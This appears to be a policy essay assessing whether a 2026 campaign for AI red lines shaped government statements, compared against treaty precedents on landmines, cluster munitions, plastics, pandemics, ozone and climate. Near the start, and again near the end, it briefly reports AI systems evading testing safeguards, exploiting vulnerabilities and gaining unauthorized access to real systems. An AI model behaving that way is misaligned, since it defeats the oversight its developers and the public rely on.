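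The timing is better explained by the incidents than by the campaign. The campaign had an early opportunity at the Delhi summit in February, but governments did not act on it. Then the Call for Control, a Security Council meeting on AI, the US–China agreement, the White House accord, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit all came within nine weeks, between 21 September and 23 November.

The wording of the Call for Control also suggests that it was a response to incidents involving AI systems more than to the Global Call. Near the beginning, it refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and its requests for testing, outside evaluators and incident reports fit those events well. If the Global Call had been the main influence, one would expect the leaders to mention red lines, prohibitions or the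 end of 2026, but they mention none of these. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names several forerunners, including the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, but not the Global Call.

Some of the movement began before July, however, so the incidents probably sped up a process that was already under way. France named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency in February, and political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, nearly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. AI was also becoming a routine subject for heads of government. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

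The campaign could have contributed to that process by preparing officials. Representatives of eight governments (counting the EU as one) attended its workshops, and the leaders of four of them (the EU, Canada, Denmark and Singapore) later signed the Call for Control. But governments that worry about AI are more likely both to attend a workshop and to sign a statement, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The organisers do not name Norway or Finland, whose leaders are listed first among the signatories, as participants.

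Warnings from inside the industry are another possible cause. The September leaders cited scientists and executives who feared that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Some of those scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, had also signed the Global Call, and Bengio's organisation, LawZero, supported the Paris Call. His influence on governments is therefore hard to separate from the campaign's.

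On the public evidence, the incidents explain the timing and content of the autumn statements better than the campaign does. Minutes or drafts could clarify how much each mattered. If early drafts of the Call for Control contained red lines or the 2026 date and negotiators removed them, the campaign had more effect than the final text suggests. If officials began drafting only after the Hugging Face attack, the incidents would look more important.

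### What would meet the deadline

The Global Call's deadline is 31 December 2026, and the FAQ sets a much easier standard for meeting it than the signed text does. Under the FAQ, either the General Assembly resolution or the ministerial statement would be enough. States would only need to initiate the resolution by the deadline, so even a formal draft might count. A political agreement that named some red lines and a way to enforce them would go further than the FAQ requires, and might meet the signed text's standard on a lenient reading.

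As of early December 2026, none of these had publicly appeared. The September leaders did not launch negotiations, and the reported commitments from Paris would not do so either. Guterres's framework comes closest to opening a negotiation, but it was a request from the UN Secretary-General, not a decision by UN members. The General Assembly could still act before the end of the month, but no sponsor for a resolution had publicly come forward.

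Several governments and institutions already had later dates planned. Libnanews reported that the United Kingdom planned to give AI a prominent place in its 2027 G20 presidency. Guterres's year runs until November 2027, and the talks on autonomous weapons run until 2028.

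## Treaties that began with a date and an undefined limit

In February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude a treaty by 2008 against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They had not agreed which munitions those were, but they adopted a treaty in May 2008 and opened it for signature that December. This is the closest precedent for the Global Call's aim. Talks on plastic pollution also began with a deadline and an undefined limit, but they missed the deadline at the end of 2024 and have still not produced a treaty.

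### The promise in Oslo

A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from the ground, that can scatter hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill people years after a war. Israel used these weapons heavily in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that decides by consensus and now deals with autonomous weapons, agreed only to hold more expert discussions. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited governments to a separate conference in Oslo.

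Of the 49 states at the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions, all but Poland, Romania and Japan approved the outcome, Swissinfo reported. In the *Oslo Declaration* (2007), the others committed themselves to a binding ban on using, producing, transferring and stockpiling the munitions, and to helping survivors and clearing contaminated land. They also scheduled meetings in Lima, Vienna and Dublin.

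The phrase "unacceptable harm" allowed governments with opposite aims to join. Britain, France and Germany could expect to keep the weapons they considered reliable enough, while others could expect a ban on nearly all of them. Habryka predicted that people who sign such a text will later discover that they wanted different things. These governments did discover this, but they still finished the treaty.

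However, the governments started with much more than the Global Call offers. Their declaration named a type of weapon and four acts to ban, and left open only which weapons of that type the ban would cover. They also set themselves a deadline. In a comparable AI declaration, dozens of governments would promise one another to agree by a certain date on a treaty that bans, for example, releasing self-replicating systems that pose an unacceptable danger.

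### How "unacceptable harm" became a list of features

*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) describes two camps that formed during the talks. Military allies of the United States, with France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain especially active, wanted exceptions for weapons they owned or hoped to buy. A broad group of mainly developing countries, including Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon, wanted no such exceptions, so they were nicknamed "teetotallers".

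For the Vienna meeting in December 2007, the seven governments leading the process wrote a discussion paper that removed the words "unacceptable harm" from the definition. The paper treated cluster munitions in general as banned and left three spaces for exceptions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to persuade the others to add an exception for it.

Delegates filled two of the spaces in Vienna with munitions that do not scatter explosives. The allies hoped the third would cover their own weapons. One candidate was the M85, a bomblet that in some versions destroys itself if it fails to go off. A Norwegian defence institute, a Norwegian aid organisation and a British bomb-disposal expert studied test data and the ground in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the M85. They concluded that the self-destruct feature did not make the weapon acceptable. If, for example, 1% of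 bomblets fail in tests but 10% fail in battle, an attack with 10,000 of them leaves 1,000 unexploded instead of the 100 expected from the tests.

Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, led the Dublin talks on the definition. He let the UN, the Red Cross and campaigners attend, questioned governments about the humanitarian effects of the exceptions they wanted, and often asked an independent explosives expert for an assessment. By Thursday of the first week he had a draft of the third exception with four conditions. Negotiators added a minimum weight in the second week.

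Article 2 of the convention, in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008), defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes munitions that release flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff (material that confuses radar), those designed exclusively for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also excludes a munition with explosive submunitions if the munition meets all five of these conditions:

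- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it.
- Each has an electronic feature that makes it permanently inoperable, for example when a battery runs out.

This exception exempted the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, shells whose submunitions search for individual vehicles, from the ban. A shell with twelve such submunitions would be illegal even if all twelve worked perfectly.

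The convention's negotiators replaced the question of how much harm is unacceptable with features that an inspector can count, weigh or find in a design. They set no maximum failure rate, so a weapon with nine submunitions that often fail could be legal if each had the required electronics. One AI researcher described this trade-off when he warned that a red line becomes more detached from the danger as it becomes more concrete. The negotiators accepted it and got a rule that governments could apply to their own stockpiles.

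### American forces and the last days in Dublin

The United States did not attend the Dublin talks but influenced them through its allies. The draft treaty banned helping anyone use cluster munitions, and the allies feared that their soldiers could break the law by serving alongside American troops who fired them. An American official claimed that the treaty would keep US Navy ships out of disaster relief, because most American units carried the weapons.

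Negotiators addressed the allies' concern with Article 21, which allows parties to cooperate militarily with states outside the treaty. A party still may not use the weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. Campaigners sharply criticised the article because it lets a party fight alongside an army that uses weapons the party has renounced.

American bases caused a harder dispute. Britain was legally responsible for bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, where the United States probably stored cluster munitions. Britain wanted the treaty to let parties "host" foreign forces that stored these weapons. Many delegations saw this as a loophole, and by early in the second week it was clear they would not accept it.

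Britain gave way on the second Tuesday and accepted a text that did not mention hosting. *The Guardian* reported that the government was preparing to scrap its entire arsenal of cluster bombs, and Prime Minister Gordon Brown confirmed the next day that Britain would support a ban on all those it then had in service. Retired British generals had called for such a ban in *The Times* on the day the conference opened, which made it hard for the government to argue that the army needed the weapons.

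The conference's president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, issued a complete text on Wednesday and refused to change it, in case changes caused the whole agreement to fail. He made one exception. Lebanon would not agree unless the treaty "strongly" encouraged states that had used the weapons to help clear them, so he inserted the word as a "correction" once Britain had consented. Zambia, speaking for the African states, accepted the text but warned that those states would reconsider if anyone else reopened it.

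The rules of procedure had strengthened O'Ceallaigh's position. Only states that had endorsed a declaration in Wellington that February, which affirmed the aim of concluding a treaty in May, could take part fully. There were 107 such states, and another 20 attended as observers without a vote. The participants had to seek general agreement first, but could then decide by a two-thirds majority. If all 107 voted, it would take 36 to block a text. The conference adopted the treaty without a vote, but the possibility of one gave each government less reason to hold out.

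China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed outside the treaty. They continued to discuss cluster munitions in the consensus forum, where a one-page working definition in early 2008 contained 40 square brackets and more than 50 possible combinations of wording. Those talks collapsed in 2011. States outside the treaty remained free to use and supply the weapons, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine.

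### The ban on landmines

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty on anti-personnel mines. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring the mines, so governments knew from the start which weapons they would have to give up.

The treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, but its drafters still had to define them. It covers mines designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Some anti-vehicle mines also explode when somebody tampers with them, so the drafters specified that this feature alone does not make them anti-personnel mines. Because the ban was complete, they did not have to decide which anti-personnel mines did acceptable harm.

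The organisers again required states to endorse the aim before joining the final negotiations. The United States requested several exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. Negotiators adopted the text in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in December.

The mine ban treaty took just over 11 months from its opening conference to an adopted text, and the cluster munitions treaty took about 15. Cluster munitions were harder to define, which may explain part of the difference, but two cases are too few to show this. The Global Call also gave governments about 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty therefore shows that governments can adopt a treaty text in that time, at least when they have already committed themselves to a treaty.

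At the time of the Oslo conference, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch cited the mine treaty as proof that states could conclude such agreements without the United States, Russia and China. News On 6, an Oklahoma broadcaster, also reported his claim that these powers had stopped deploying the mines and that civilian casualties had halved since 1997. That would mean a treaty can change how non-members behave, but Goose campaigned for the ban, and other causes may have contributed to the fall in casualties.

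The effect also has limits. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention. These countries had accepted the ban when they thought they could do without mines, and changed their minds as they grew more afraid of a Russian attack.

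### The plastics talks

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member can take part, decided that governments should negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. The mandate, in the copy from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, requests talks "with the ambition of completing its work by the end of 2024". This is a weaker commitment than Oslo's because the deadline is an ambition rather than a promise.

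The mandate also left the central limit undefined. It calls for an approach covering the "full life cycle of plastic" and says the treaty "could include both binding and voluntary approaches", according to the text on Ecolex, a database of environmental law. Production is part of the life cycle, so a government that wanted to cap new plastic could cite the mandate. An oil exporter could answer that better product design and recycling also address the life cycle, and that any measures on production should be voluntary.

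Both the plastics mandate and the Oslo Declaration contained a phrase broad enough for opposing sides to accept. The governments most opposed to a ban stayed away from Oslo, but opponents of a production limit joined the plastics talks and could use the mandate's wording to resist one.

They could also use the unsettled rules on voting. At a session in Paris in 2023, delegates spent about two days arguing over a draft rule that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and then postponed the question. Without an accepted voting rule, the chair had to look for a text that nobody would block.

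Delegates met in Busan, South Korea, in November and December 2024 for what was planned as the final session. More than 100 countries supported a proposal, led by Panama, for a global target to reduce plastic production. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers rejected limits on production, and the session ended without a treaty.

The next attempt, in Geneva in August 2025, also failed, even though the chair proposed a draft with no limit on production. Many of the governments that wanted a limit refused the draft because they saw the limit as the main purpose of the treaty. News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) lists production, chemicals, financing and implementation among the remaining disputes.

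The chair then resigned. Governments met for one day in February 2026 to deal with the vacancy and held no substantive talks, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. They elected Julio Cordano of Chile, as Jennifer D. reported in *Traité plastique* (2026).

Cordano has tried to restart the talks through informal meetings in Nairobi and Bangkok. In August he published an "Aid to Negotiations", a reference paper for delegates. In Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*, Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained that the paper puts references to production in brackets or omits them. In The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, Cordano insists that production is still open for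 discussion and says he still wants a universal treaty adopted by consensus.

Campaigners and journalists could not attend the Bangkok talks, whereas MacKay had let outsiders hear governments defend their exceptions. Closed meetings may help delegates make concessions, but they also let a government oppose a limit without explaining why in public.

Jendrischik's *Plastikabkommen* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement by late November 2026 and that the next formal round was due in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible then, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). If governments do reach a deal in March, they will have taken about five years to do work they planned to finish in under three.

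### A pandemic agreement with a missing annex

Members of the World Health Organization began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and aimed to finish by May 2024. They missed that date but adopted the agreement in May 2025. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reported that they could adopt it only by putting off the most contentious details.

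Those details belong in an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Wealthy countries want laboratories everywhere to get rapid access to data on new pathogens, so that companies can develop vaccines quickly. Lower-income countries want guarantees that they will receive some of those vaccines in return, because wealthy countries bought enough doses during the COVID-19 pandemic to vaccinate their populations several times over.

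Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines produced in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO. The dispute is about when companies would have to commit. One proposal would require a contract before a company could use the data, and another would require one only before the company sold the resulting product. Companies would find that the later contract hindered research less, but lower-income countries would have lost much of their bargaining power by then.

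The annex was due in May 2026. Governments missed that date too and extended the talks by a year, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. Another two weeks of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the new target of May 2027.

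Governments cannot start ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. They are still negotiating basic terms. In September they were discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

An AI agreement that left its thresholds to an annex could likewise formally meet its deadline without yet binding any developer. In the meantime, some states might make their own arrangements. The United States, for example, left the WHO and is signing bilateral deals that trade health aid for pathogen data, which reduces what other countries can offer in the multilateral talks.

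### Ozone and climate

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to protect the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Governments had not yet settled on limits when they attached a resolution calling for a conference, "if possible in 1987", to adopt a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were suspected of destroying ozone.

Governments met the date by adopting the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them first to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then to cut it by 20% and later by 50%. Developing countries with low consumption could delay these steps by ten years. Parties also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out risked losing customers and suppliers.

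Unlike the campaigns on mines and cluster munitions, the ozone talks included the main producers. The protocol could not enter into force until states responsible for two thirds of world consumption had joined. American producers had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, partly because they preferred them to strict national rules that would apply only to them. Substitutes for CFCs also looked feasible. In 1990 governments went further and agreed to end production of the main CFCs.

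Climate negotiators also started with a framework, but reducing greenhouse gases would have affected almost every part of the economy. The 1992 convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define "dangerous". In 1995 governments agreed to set limits for developed countries by 1997. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol on time, and it required those countries to cut their combined emissions by at least 5% from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and large developing countries had no binding targets.

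In 2011 governments set another deadline, 2015, and again left the limits open. They met it with the Paris Agreement by letting each country choose its own contribution. Countries are legally required to submit a national target but not to achieve it. The agreement sets a common aim of keeping warming well below 2°C but does not divide the necessary cuts between countries. A deadline can therefore produce an agreement even when decisions require consensus, if each state remains free to set its own limit.

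| Subject | Target date | Limit at the start | Forum and decision rule | Result | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | December 1997 | Complete ban | Willing states; two-thirds vote possible | Treaty on time | United States, Russia, China |
| Cluster munitions | End of 2008 | Weapons causing "unacceptable harm" | Willing states; two-thirds vote possible | Treaty on time | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan |
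| Plastics | End of 2024 | "Full life cycle"; production unsettled | All UN members; voting rule disputed | No treaty by late 2026 | None; opponents took part |
| Pandemics | May 2024 | Fair access to vaccines; terms unsettled | WHO members; consensus sought | Adopted a year late, annex unfinished | United States |
| Ozone | 1987 | Control of CFCs, without figures | UN conference that included the main producers | Protocol on time, with numerical cuts | China and India until the early 1990s |
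| Climate | 1997, then 2015 | "Dangerous" interference | UN members; consensus | Both on time; national targets after 2015 | United States (from Kyoto) |

### Conditions for success

Negotiating without a consensus rule helped produce the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Cluster munitions allow an unusually direct comparison, because governments discussed them in two forums at once and only the forum without a veto produced a treaty. However, the forums also had different members. If Russia and the United States had come to the Dublin negotiations with dozens of supporters, a two-thirds rule might not have been enough to produce a treaty.

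The FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Borrie criticises the consensus forum on conventional weapons for favouring the lowest common denominator, a limitation that the Oslo process avoided. The Global Call's organisers accept this limitation, but they have a good reason to start with what rivals share, because they want all of the main AI powers to join.

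It also helped when governments agreed that something was doing harm. People who had lost limbs to cluster munitions attended the conference in Dublin, and Borrie credits them with reminding delegates of their responsibilities. But governments also need to agree on what causes the harm and who should pay to prevent it. Few governments deny that pandemics or plastic waste do harm, yet negotiations on both are stuck. Full scientific certainty was not necessary for the Montreal Protocol, which negotiators concluded before scientists had established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

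How little the joining states had to give up may explain more than any of these factors. Many of the governments that met in Dublin did not depend on cluster munitions, and some former British generals thought the army could do without them. Makers of CFCs could sell substitutes. Oil exporters, by contrast, have no obvious replacement for the income they would lose under a cap on plastic. The withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that what states give up still matters after a treaty is in force.

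What a government gives up by joining a treaty depends on how the treaty defines its limit. Article 2 reduced this for Germany, France and Sweden by allowing their guided shells, and Article 21 reduced it for allies of the United States. Governments started with an undefined limit and then won support by adding exceptions. This partly supports Segerie's approach, but the negotiators knew which weapons each exception would allow. The effect of an exception for an AI system is harder to judge, because neither its developer nor a rival government may know what the system will be able to do a year later.

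### The same conditions applied to frontier AI

Like CFCs, frontier AI is made by a small number of companies, but a coalition without those companies' home countries can do less about AI than about mines. A state that joins the cluster munitions convention must destroy its own stockpile, normally within eight years, so each new member reduces the danger. But if 100 countries without a frontier developer banned the training of certain models, they would not prevent any training now under way in the United States or China.

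The 20 countries behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models could still copy the Oslo process by admitting only states that endorse the aim, allowing decisions by a two-thirds vote and setting a date. That would probably give them a treaty, but it would need some way to affect companies in the two countries outside it.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are a precedent for the market-access rules that LaForge and Orr, and later Macron, proposed for AI. Such rules would do little against a model that a government wants for its own armed forces, or that a company uses internally to build better models.

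Negotiators could instead copy the ozone protocol's threshold for entry into force, so that the treaty took effect only after states with two thirds of the world's frontier computing capacity had ratified it. No state would then have to comply while the leading developers were not bound by it. But a state with more than a third of that capacity could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, and the United States probably has that much.

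Scientists in the United States and China are closer to agreement about the harm than their governments are. The Global Call's signatories include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The break-ins of July 2026 gave governments a concrete example of AI systems acting outside their developers' control, but they are much weaker evidence than delegates had in Dublin, where they could point to particular weapons, contaminated fields and injured people. Several proposed red lines concern harms that have not happened, and waiting for comparable evidence of some of them, such as permanently losing control of AI, would defeat the purpose.

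How much a party gives up by joining depends on the limit. It gives up almost nothing under a rule on nuclear launches and a great deal under a ban on AI that improves itself. Limits on things that have a substitute, as CFCs did, fall in between. A company that can remove a model's ability to help with biological weapons and still sell the model loses much less than one that has to withdraw it.

A narrow, low-cost agreement that includes the main producers therefore looks achievable, as the ozone protocol was. The stricter limits on frontier AI are more like limits on plastics, because the states that would lose most from them are also the ones whose consent matters most.

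### Campaigns that never reached negotiation

All the cases in this comparison reached formal negotiations, which makes calls with open terms look more successful than they probably are. Suppose 100 campaigns ask for an agreement by a certain date, ten of them get governments to negotiate, and five of those produce a treaty. Somebody who studied only the ten would find a success rate of 50%, although the rate for all 100 was 5%.

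Even an agreed mandate may not lead to negotiations. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed on a mandate in 1995. More than thirty years later, substantive negotiations have not begun, so the case never appears in lists of treaties that took too long or were too weak.

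The missing campaigns also limit what can be learned from the successful ones. Mines, cluster munitions and CFCs all had identifiable harms and affordable alternatives, but some forgotten campaigns may have had them too. To find out how often these conditions lead to a treaty, researchers would need a list of campaigns compiled regardless of outcome, including those that no government ever answered. The Global Call would be on that list, but it would not be in the table because, as of early December 2026, no government had publicly proposed a treaty on red lines.
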